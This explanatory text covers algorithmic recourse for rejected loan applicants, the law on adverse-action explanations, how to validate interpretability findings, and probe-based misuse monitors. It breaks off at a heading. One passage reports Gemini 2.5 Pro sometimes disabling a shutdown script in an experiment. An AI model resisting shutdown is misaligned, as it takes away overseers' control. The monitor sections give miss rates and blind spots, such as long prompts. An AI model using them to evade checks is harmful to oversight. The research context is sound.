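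### Recourse: what a rejected applicant could change

People subject to an automated decision have the least access. They rarely see the model and usually get only one letter about the decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by altering inputs they can change.

Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 5:

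score = 2 × income in tens of thousands − 3 × number of late payments

An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one late payment scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the lender refuses the loan. A feature-attribution method explains this by comparing the applicant with a reference, for example a typical customer who earns 35,000, has no late payments and scores 7. The late payment accounts for three points of the four-point difference and the lower income for one, so the method gives the late payment as the main reason. That is correct, but the applicant can't undo a late payment. Recourse starts from what the applicant can still change, which here is income. Solving 2x − 3 = 5 gives x = 4, so an income of 40,000 would be enough to get the loan.

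With more features, Ustun and colleagues find the answer by solving an optimization problem:

minimize cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's data, a is a change to it, f is the model, and +1 means approval. A(x) is the set of changes the applicant could make. It excludes any change to age, for example, and allows someone to gain a doctorate but not lose one. The cost function measures how hard a change is. In one version, a rise from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as harder than a rise from the 50th to the 55th.

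For a linear model like the lender's formula, standard software either finds the easiest change that would work or proves that none exists. The proof matters because a search that finds nothing may have missed a change that would work.

Ustun and colleagues repeat the search to produce a list of alternatives, which they call a flipset. One credit-card customer in their data could have reversed a refusal by making a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing, or by having a zero balance in four of the past six months instead of one. They warn that people may follow such a list and still fail if they also unknowingly change a feature that the list omits. Lenders may object to precise explanations because they make a model easier to copy. Campaigners in Germany have tried to reconstruct a national credit score from data that the public sent in.

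The same analysis gives the developer something to act on. Using data on 30,000 credit-card customers, Ustun and colleagues varied a setting that makes a model use fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but at some settings everyone the model refused had recourse, while at others many people had none. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can change. A developer could replace it with one that records only recent defaults. Likewise, if the lender in the example counted only the past two years' late payments, the applicant could wait for them to stop counting.

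The choice of training data also affects how hard recourse is. Using a second dataset, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on everyone and another without anyone under 35. They measured difficulty as the largest percentile shift a person would need in any single feature. For the typical young adult, this was 14 percentiles under the model trained on everyone and 66 under the other.

### Advice that can't be followed or doesn't work

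According to Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, lenders typically explain a refusal with a letter listing the features that score highest under an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME. They tested this practice on three public credit datasets. On one of them, 41.0% of the people whom a linear model refused could have won approval by changing a single feature, 36.8% would have had to change several at once, and 22.2% had no recourse. Each letter could name up to four features, but 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained none that would have reversed the refusal by itself. SHAP therefore identified a feature that would work for about 55% of the people who needed to change only one, and LIME did so for about 18%.

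Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, helped only a little, and 70.3% of the SHAP lists still contained no feature that would work alone. The problem was smaller in the largest dataset, where the original figure for SHAP was 46.8%.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to a feature that would lead to approval. Suppose the applicant in the example could reach any income from 31,000 to 50,000, in steps of 1,000. Of these 20 incomes, 11 are high enough for approval, so income has a score of 55%. Late payments have a score of zero, because their number can only rise. The letter would therefore mention income and leave out the late payment.

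Letters need to include an amount and a direction, because naming the right feature isn't always enough. With a more flexible model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit and would have been approved at 66%, but not at 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have been approved only by earning at least 581 less. A letter that listed "monthly income" would have led this person to try to earn more. A lender who finds cases like these might also want to replace the model.

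These figures are all best cases, because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. One applicant may be able to reach an income of 40,000 while another, who cares for a sick parent, cannot. A lender has to ask applicants to find out which changes each of them can make.

Changing one fact about a person's life can also change others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of someone who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves applicants if their salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. If the balance stays the same, the person needs a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of any extra pay, a raise to $85,000 adds $3,000 to the balance and is enough, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. Ignoring savings would therefore overestimate the raise needed by a factor of two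 and a half.

The advice can also fail because of side effects. To reach 40,000, the applicant in the earlier example might take a second job, buy a car on credit to commute, and miss a car payment. The score would then be 8 − 6 = 2, lower than before. Karimi and colleagues would include such effects in the optimization, but their method requires already knowing how income, savings and debts influence one another, which a lender's records alone don't establish.

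Most advice takes time to follow, and the lender's rule may change in the meantime. If the applicant spends a year reaching 40,000 and the lender has since raised the cut-off from 5 to 6, the new score of 5 is no longer enough. De Toni, Teso and colleagues show in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) that advice can stop working even if the model stays the same, because incomes, prices and other conditions drift. In their simulations, recourse methods became less reliable as the drift increased, including methods that already allowed for uncertainty about the person's data. They offer a method that plans for the date when the person will reapply, but it needs a good forecast of how conditions will change.

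Applicants also compete with each other. If a lender can make only 100 loans a month, each person who follows its advice makes it harder for the rest to get a loan. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) addresses this competition by training a system to give advice that remains valid for a fixed period. A lender could get much the same result without an algorithm by promising to honour the 40,000 figure for a year. The lender would then bear the risk that conditions change, which it is better able to do than the applicant.

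### Directive explanations, and how people rate them

An applicant who is given a target income of 40,000 still needs to know how to earn it. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) defines a directive explanation as one that lists actions that would take the person from their current situation to the target. The paper treats finding these actions as a planning problem, in which a program searches for a series of actions and accounts for each one's cost and chance of failure.

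In a test of whether people want such advice, 54 online participants played a loan officer in 15 scenarios and ranked three explanations for the customer. The first gave only a target, such as a lower debt-to-income ratio. The second added a general action, such as reducing total debt, and the third added a specific step, such as paying off a car loan. Participants ranked the explanation with the specific step first 49% of the time, the one with the general action 26%, and the target alone 25%.

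The exception involved a customer who earned $30,000 and needed more than $42,000. The directive explanations suggested a promotion, a new job or a second job, and many participants found them "condescending" or impolite. One pointed out that the customer might not be able to increase his income. The applicant in the worked example, who needs another 10,000 a year, might well feel the same. No participant was refused a loan as part of the study, so it shows what people think a customer should hear, not what customers find useful.

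An overlapping team later built a questionnaire to replace researchers' intuitions about which explanations are actionable. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, started with five existing instruments from patient education, management research, shared medical decision-making and online security advice. They collected 22 questions, dropped or merged those that overlapped or didn't fit, and ended up with seven statements for the user to rate. These cover whether the information

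- is clear and easy to understand
- helps the person understand the reasons for the decision
- is relevant to their circumstances
- is socially appropriate
- lets them find and correct misunderstandings about their situation
- lets them identify at least one feasible action
- lets them break an action into explicit steps.

The team tested the questionnaire on 165 online participants, split almost evenly between two studies. In one, people saw pairs of explanations and picked the more "actionable" one, without a definition of the word. In the other, people rated single explanations with the questionnaire. Some participants imagined being loan applicants, and others imagined supervising an employee who might resign. The explanations were directive, counterfactual (a target without steps) or prototypical (a typical case from the data).

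In the paired comparisons, people preferred directive explanations to counterfactual ones and counterfactual ones to prototypes. On the questionnaire, directives also scored higher than prototypes on most items, but they differed much less from counterfactuals. Loan applicants rated directives above counterfactuals on two of the seven items, the reasons and the steps, and supervisors did so only on the steps. Neither group found directives significantly better for identifying a feasible action. One participant thought the average person already knows how to improve a credit score. So an accurate target may be enough for many applicants, and advice on how to reach it is worth adding mainly where the steps aren't obvious.

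Singh and colleagues treat the agreement between the two studies as evidence that the questionnaire works. This evidence is fairly weak because both studies measure opinions about hypothetical situations. The ratings can't show whether an action would succeed. A letter advising the applicant to pay off a car loan might score well on all seven items even though the lender's formula ignores debt. The lender could discover the mistake by running the formula on the changed data, and could learn whether people follow good advice by tracking who reapplies. Singh and colleagues say that their tool measures perceived actionability and that its relation to what people do is still unknown.

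### What the law entitles people to

A rejected applicant may also believe the decision was wrong, and contesting it takes different information from changing one's circumstances. If the late payment in the example is a recording error, the attribution is what the applicant needs, because correcting the record raises the score to 6. Advice to earn 40,000 would distract the applicant from correcting it.

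In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders who refuse credit to give the principal reasons in an adverse-action notice. Cheon and colleagues describe three purposes of these notices, which are to expose discrimination, let people correct errors and help them succeed next time. But lenders only have to give reasons, and the official commentary on the rules allows them to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore lawfully list "late payments" and "income" without mentioning 40,000, which lets the applicant contest the reasons but may not tell them what to change.

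The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, also focuses on people's ability to contest decisions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. When a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

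The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone isn't enough. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the ruling doesn't limit it to data the person can change. The court's main concern was that people should be able to use their rights under Article 22. A lender might therefore comply by telling an applicant that it would have approved the loan without the late payment, although this offers no recourse.

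Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in credit and hiring. If such a decision significantly and adversely affects someone, they can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Here too, the right doesn't extend to being told how to get a better outcome.

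It is less clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The Act originally set 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so anyone who invokes it before December 2027 may have to argue that it already applies.

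All of these laws allow a lender to do more than they require. In the example letter, the lender could tell the applicant that the late payment counted most against them and explain how to dispute it if the record is wrong. The lender could also say that, if the record is right, it will approve the same application at any time in the next 12 months if the applicant's income is 40,000 or more.

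## Checking the finding against simpler methods and new conditions

A lender can check the promise in its letter by running its formula again with an income of 40,000. A claim about what happens inside a neural network needs other tests before an outsider relies on it. There are four, and a team should run them in this order, because failing an early test often makes the later ones unnecessary:

1. The finding does better than the best simple method that costs the same.
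2. Changing the component that the finding identifies has the predicted effect.
3. The change leaves the model's unrelated abilities intact.
4. The result holds with other random seeds, other inputs and other models, including larger ones.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and other baselines

A team that wants a model to write about baseball can add a baseball direction to the model's internal activity, or it can just ask the model to do so. Orgad and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with simpler alternatives like prompting.

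*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison for 500 concepts on two versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. A second language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. For each steering method, the team used half the instructions to choose the best steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

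The team also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen text with the concept higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
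| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting steered the model far better than any method that adds a direction to the model's internal activity. Of those methods, ReFT-r1, which the team developed, came closest. The best detection methods used internal activity, but counting words worked nearly as well, partly because a language model had written the test texts and left statistical traces in them.

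A fair comparison also has to account for the resources each method needs. The probe and the other supervised methods needed 144 labelled examples for each concept. An SAE needs no labelled examples, but training one takes much more compute. A prompted detector needs no training, but running it means paying for a language model to read every text.

SAEs did badly partly because their features had poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features of the larger Gemma model to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. With the labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but below prompting.

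This is a real improvement for SAEs, but the parity with LoRA is less certain. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used the original concepts. When they retested prompting with the new, simpler labels, it scored higher, and LoRA might have too. They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions, but that doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the right output. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

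Prompting isn't always the obvious alternative. A prompt meant to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested may reveal the test by mentioning it.

### Why reconstruction scores misled Google DeepMind

Researchers have often judged SAEs by how accurately their features reconstruct the model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving this accuracy. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how the team had tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

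The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, including harmless requests that looked harmful. An ordinary linear probe did better on these unfamiliar prompts than classifiers built on SAE features, with an AUROC of 0.999. The researchers had expected SAEs to have the advantage, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data, and about 20 features together did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

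Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity. This reduced performance by only 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. A reconstruction score can't be used to detect this problem, because it measures the size of the errors, not their effect on a task.

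A high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of four leading types of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different sets of features can rebuild the same activity about equally well, so a good score doesn't show which set is right.

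Other researchers had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested SAEs in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce or wrongly labelled data. SAEs sometimes outperformed other methods on single datasets, but adding them to a combination of those methods did not consistently improve performance. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". The improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

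SAEs did help the Google DeepMind team explore its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before training its classifiers. The cleaning also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and Engels found that simpler methods could expose such patterns too.

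### Proxy tasks and simple methods first

After these results, the Google DeepMind team decided to measure its progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task stands in for a goal that nobody can test directly. It has an objective score and can be done on today's models. For example, if the goal is to catch a future model that hides its aims, a proxy task might be to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a current model. A proxy task is well chosen if success would make the researchers more confident that they can reach the real goal.

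The team also tries simple methods first. It reads the model's written reasoning, changes the prompt or trains a probe, and develops something more complicated only if these fail. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. The researchers explained this behaviour without examining the model's internal activity. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't follow together, rather than resisting being switched off, as it had appeared to be. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

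Joshi and colleagues object to relying on proxy tasks alone, an approach they attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025). They argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. A lie detector that recognizes only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well in a test but miss the lies that matter. This risk is a good reason to test the detector under new conditions, but not to abandon proxy tasks, because reconstruction scores have the same weakness and are further from any practical goal.

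### Changing the component and checking the prediction

A method that detects a concept well can still identify a component that has little influence on the model's behaviour. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering the model toward it. Joshi and colleagues explain what different kinds of evidence can establish, using the example of a model that refuses some requests.

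Correlational evidence doesn't show that a layer produces a behavior. For example, a probe might predict refusals from one layer's activity only because something in an earlier layer affects both.

Researchers get interventional evidence by changing a layer's activity and counting how often the model then refuses. If refusals increase, changing that layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the same change might not work on new kinds of prompts.

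A counterfactual claim concerns a single case. Suppose the model answered a request it should have refused. The claim is that a certain change in its activity would have made it refuse that request. Even if this is true, the same change may not work on other requests.

The evidence a person needs depends on the decision. A company that wants a monitor needs only a correlation, provided it persists in the company's own traffic. The vendor of the résumé screener needs interventional evidence before it removes the direction for employment gaps. A rejected job applicant who asks whether she was denied an interview because of the gap needs evidence about her own case. She can't infer the answer from the average effect of eight points, because some applicants might gain 20 points without the gap and others none.

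A network can process the same case twice, so the vendor could answer her by changing the dates on her résumé and submitting it again, which needs only black-box access. Running the original résumé without the gap direction would be less reliable, because a direction may combine several concepts. If the gap direction also carries information about age, the new score reflects the removal of both. This is partly why Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without further supervision or assumptions.

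To test a mechanism, a team should write down the effect it expects and its size, then make two changes. Removing the component from inputs that contain it tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and adding it to inputs that lack it tests whether it is enough to cause the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both, but add that an average effect doesn't prove the component was necessary in any one case. The finding fails if the output doesn't change as predicted, or if a random direction of the same size changes it about as much. The random control matters because, as they note, automatically written descriptions of features have scored well even on random structure.

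Correlation can still be a good way to find candidates. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features mainly for being active on posts with a certain tag, and were surprised by how well these features steered the model. Dropping the one part of their selection that measured a feature's effect on the output made only a modest difference, but they had to steer the model to learn this.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They judged a claim's strength largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", which researchers may use out of habit. An executive or auditor who doesn't know this is likely to take the verbs literally. A team should therefore tell them what it measured, for example that removing a direction reduced refusals from 90% to 20% on 500 test prompts, without claiming that the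 direction "encodes" refusal.

### Checking what else the change affects

A change that has the predicted effect may also damage something else. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method they tested. In the earlier layers, the concept itself also became less noticeable once steering passed a certain strength. A demonstration that measures only the concept can therefore look successful even when the model has become useless for ordinary work.

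Standard capability tests can reveal such damage if the team runs them with the change applied at the strength it intends to use. The team should also test cases that resemble the target. After removing the gap direction, for example, the résumé screener should still distinguish a qualified nurse with a gap from an unqualified applicant with a gap. The change fails if it reduces performance by more than the deployer can accept. An average score can hide such a reduction, because a model that has become much worse only at Spanish may score almost as well as before on a broad test that is mostly in English.

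A probe used as a monitor passes this test automatically, because it reads the model's activity without changing it. Any harm to users comes from what the company does when the probe raises a false alarm.

### Trying other seeds, inputs and models

Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same method can give different results, and the finding should not depend on one lucky run. Kramár and colleagues trained each design of their Gemini probe 100 times and kept the run that did best on a separate validation set. This lowered the error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical run. Among typical runs, the best design had an error of 2.5% and the simplest 6.4%, so the choice of design mattered much more than luck. The problem is more serious for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper in which Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the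 same data learn different features.

Changing the inputs can affect a probe's results far more than changing the random seed. The simplest Gemini probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 13.7% of cyber-attack requests in short prompts and 99.1% in very long ones. The redesigned probe missed 3.0% of the long ones, although the team had trained it only on short prompts. Training on long prompts would also have solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. Another design missed none of the long attack requests but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, so a team should report both misses and false alarms for each condition.

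Explanations can change with the inputs too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe earlier work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which a neuron seemed to mean different things depending on the dataset researchers used to study it. A team that labels a feature using news articles should therefore check the label on medical records before a hospital relies on it.

A result may also disappear in a larger model. On the smaller Gemma model, ReFT-r1 had an average steering score of 0.57, not far below prompting at 0.71. On the larger model, prompting scored 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.52. Both models are small compared with leading commercial systems, so even the larger one's scores are weak evidence about those systems. A developer that updates its model should run the tests again, because the new version's internal activity may differ.

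### Probes as monitors in deployed models

Interpretability methods have done best against simpler ones in monitoring, where low cost matters a great deal. The table gives Kramár and colleagues' results for the probe they selected for further study and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
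| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attack requests in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attack requests in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The overall error covers further test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. By this measure the probe was slightly worse than the language model, though the uncertainty is large and neither was best on every test. But the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. This gives a company that has to check every request a strong reason to combine the two, as the team did, instead of relying on the language model alone. The team assembled the test sets, so the error rates may differ in live traffic.

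Anthropic has measured a similar system on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange between a user and the model. If it finds something suspicious, a second probe and a separate language-model classifier examine the exchange together. The company ran the system in "shadow" mode, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything.

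The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. False alarms can't have exceeded 0.05% of the traffic, since that figure includes every flag. The flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests the system missed, because nobody knew how many there were.

The new system also used less than a fortieth as much compute as a single language-model classifier that read every exchange, but probes account for only part of that saving. An intermediate version without probes, which used a small language model to select exchanges for a larger one, reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. Adding probes reduced it by a further factor of about eight. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probes and the language-model classifier seemed to detect different things, so combining them could be more reliable than using either alone.

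Both companies are reporting on their own systems, but they compared their results with those of the methods they would otherwise have used. Most interpretability findings lack such a comparison.

### What an alarm means when harmful requests are rare

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of 1,000,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are therefore true, or about 1 in 100. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

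share of alarms that are true = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

An alarm is still very informative, because it raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 1%. This justifies steps that do little harm when the alarm is false, such as having a slower and more accurate model check the request. It doesn't justify suspending users' accounts or reporting them to the police, since about 99 out of 100 of them would have done nothing wrong. Refusing every flagged request makes sense only if answering a harmful one is at least 101 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, which may be true of requests for help with a biological weapon but is hardly true of requests for help with spam.

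The absence of an alarm is more conclusive than an alarm. Only one of the 989,902 unflagged requests is harmful, so the company can reasonably answer them without another check.

Suppose a language model then checks the flagged requests, detecting 95% of the harmful ones and raising a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It has to read only about 1% of the traffic. About 94 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, few enough for staff to read. This calculation assumes the two monitors make independent mistakes. A question from someone who teaches computer security might easily set off both, so the company should measure the second monitor's false-alarm rate on requests the first has flagged.

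The number of alarms is also a poor guide to how much misuse there is. If harmful requests doubled from 100 to 200, the first monitor would raise 10,196 alarms instead of 10,098, an increase of less than 1%. An executive who watched only the total would probably miss the doubling.

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, roughly equal to the share of requests that are harmful. A small test can't establish a rate that low. If a monitor raises no alarms on 1,000 harmless requests, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The company would need to test about 30,000 harmless requests with no alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

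## Measuring whether people decide better with the finding

In the monitoring example, staff receive about 94 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and must decide which to block. Suppose the team that built the first monitor offers to highlight the words its probe responded to most strongly. The highlights may describe the probe perfectly without helping anyone tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To find out whether they help, the team has to compare the decisions of people who see the highlights with those of people who don't. Few teams do this. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only 11.8% of respondents had evaluated their explanations with a user study.

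### How to run the study

The team should assign staff to groups at random. If staff chose for themselves, the most careful people might all choose the highlights, and the team would mistake their care for an effect of the highlights. Three groups are enough for a basic study, and all of them judge the same requests:

| Group | What each person sees |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The request and the monitor's score |
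| Sham explanation | The same, with randomly chosen words highlighted |
| Real explanation | The same, with the words the probe responded to highlighted |

The sham group is like the placebo group in a drug trial. Coloured words may make people read more slowly or trust the monitor more, whichever words are coloured. The difference between the real and sham groups shows how much the content of the explanation contributes. A fourth group could receive the best simple alternative, such as a language model's one-sentence summary of the request, since the company could use that without the finding.

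Participants should resemble the eventual users. Researchers often recruit crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found that crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI help than other participants did. A study of crowdworkers might therefore underestimate how much trained staff would gain, but it might also overestimate the gain if the staff already know what the highlights show.

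Participants also need to know what counts as a good decision. According to Hullman, researchers must at least tell them the possible states and actions, how common each state is, and how the study scores each decision. Researchers must then use the same scoring rule in their analysis, but they often don't.

In the release example, the executive should hold back every model that the strong probe flags, even though only 30% of them are flawed. If the analysts just count correct guesses, they will mark this decision as a mistake 70% of the time, and executives who used the probe perfectly will look as if it had confused them.

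Hullman suggests also asking participants how likely they think each state is, and rewarding them so that answering honestly is their best choice. An executive who puts the chance of a flaw at 30% and releases the model anyway has understood the probe but needs help with the decision rule, while one who puts it at 3% needs a better explanation of the probe.

Smaller improvements take more decisions to detect. If staff are right about 70% of the time, the team needs roughly 330 decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points, and roughly 3,700 for an improvement of 3 points. These figures assume that decisions are independent. Decisions by the same person usually aren't, so the team would need more.

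### Behavioural value and human-complementary value

Guo and colleagues define the behavioural value of an explanation as the difference it makes to people's average score:

behavioural value = average score with the explanation − average score without it

This number is hard to judge by itself. A gain of 0.04 is disappointing if people could have gained 0.20, and excellent if they could have gained 0.05. Guo and colleagues therefore also define human-complementary value, which is how much useful information people leave unused when they decide without the explanation:

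human-complementary value = R(input) − R(human decisions)

R is again the average score of an ideal reasoner. For R(human decisions), the reasoner sees only what people decided, not the input, and makes the best possible use of those decisions. If half of the requests are harmful, someone who is wrong about 70% of them is as informative as someone who is right about 70%, because the reasoner can reverse their decisions.

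Suppose half of the requests in the highlighting study are harmful, and each correct decision scores 1. An ideal reasoner who knows only that proportion averages 0.50, an ideal reasoner who also reads the requests averages 0.90, and staff without highlights average 0.70. The human-complementary value is the difference between 0.90 and 0.70, or 0.20. If the highlights raise the staff's average to 0.74, their behavioural value is 0.04, a fifth of that 0.20.

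Comparing the two values helps locate a problem. If the human-complementary value is near zero, people already use nearly all the information in the input, and the team should look for a different decision to support. If it is large but the behavioural value is small, the input contains useful information that people still aren't using, so a different display or some training might help. A negative behavioural value means the explanation misleads people.

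Behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value, which is 0.40 in this example. This happens when people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only how common each state is. Guo and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the base rate could have improved their decisions.

A team can estimate human-complementary value before the full study by asking a small group to decide without explanations. But people may know things that aren't in the model's input, such as what a doctor learned from meeting the patient. Guo and colleagues check for this by giving the ideal reasoner both the input and the doctor's decisions. If it scores higher than with the input alone, the doctor had extra information, and the ceiling should include it.

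### Real heatmaps and random ones

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two published experiments. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with the help of a model's prediction. Some also saw a heatmap of the words that mattered most to the model, some saw two similar reviews, and some saw a heatmap of random words. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative.

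| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | For the model's preferred answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | By human experts | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
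| Sentiment of beer reviews | For the model's preferred answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | For both possible answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | By human experts | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

A random heatmap contains no information about the review, but it raised accuracy by 0.07. The real heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10, so only 0.03 of its effect can come from which words it highlights, and the intervals overlap enough that this difference may be chance. Without the sham group, a researcher would have credited the explanation with the whole increase.

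The most likely reason is that any highlighting made participants more willing to follow the model's prediction, which was better than their own judgement. If so, simply telling users how accurate the model is might help them as much. The highlighting would also do harm whenever the model was wrong.

In the sentiment task, the effects were close to zero. Guo and colleagues write that their framework would have predicted this, because the explanations contained almost no information that participants' own decisions lacked. Most people can tell whether a review is positive, but they are much worse at spotting deception, where their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information. Guo and colleagues did not make this prediction before the experiments, so it is weaker evidence for their framework than if they had.

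In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians when an AI model is wrong, which is one of the main reasons for providing them. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, and randomly chose which clinicians would see explanations with the model's predictions. Without the model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations therefore did little to protect clinicians from the biased model.

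### What the meta-analyses add

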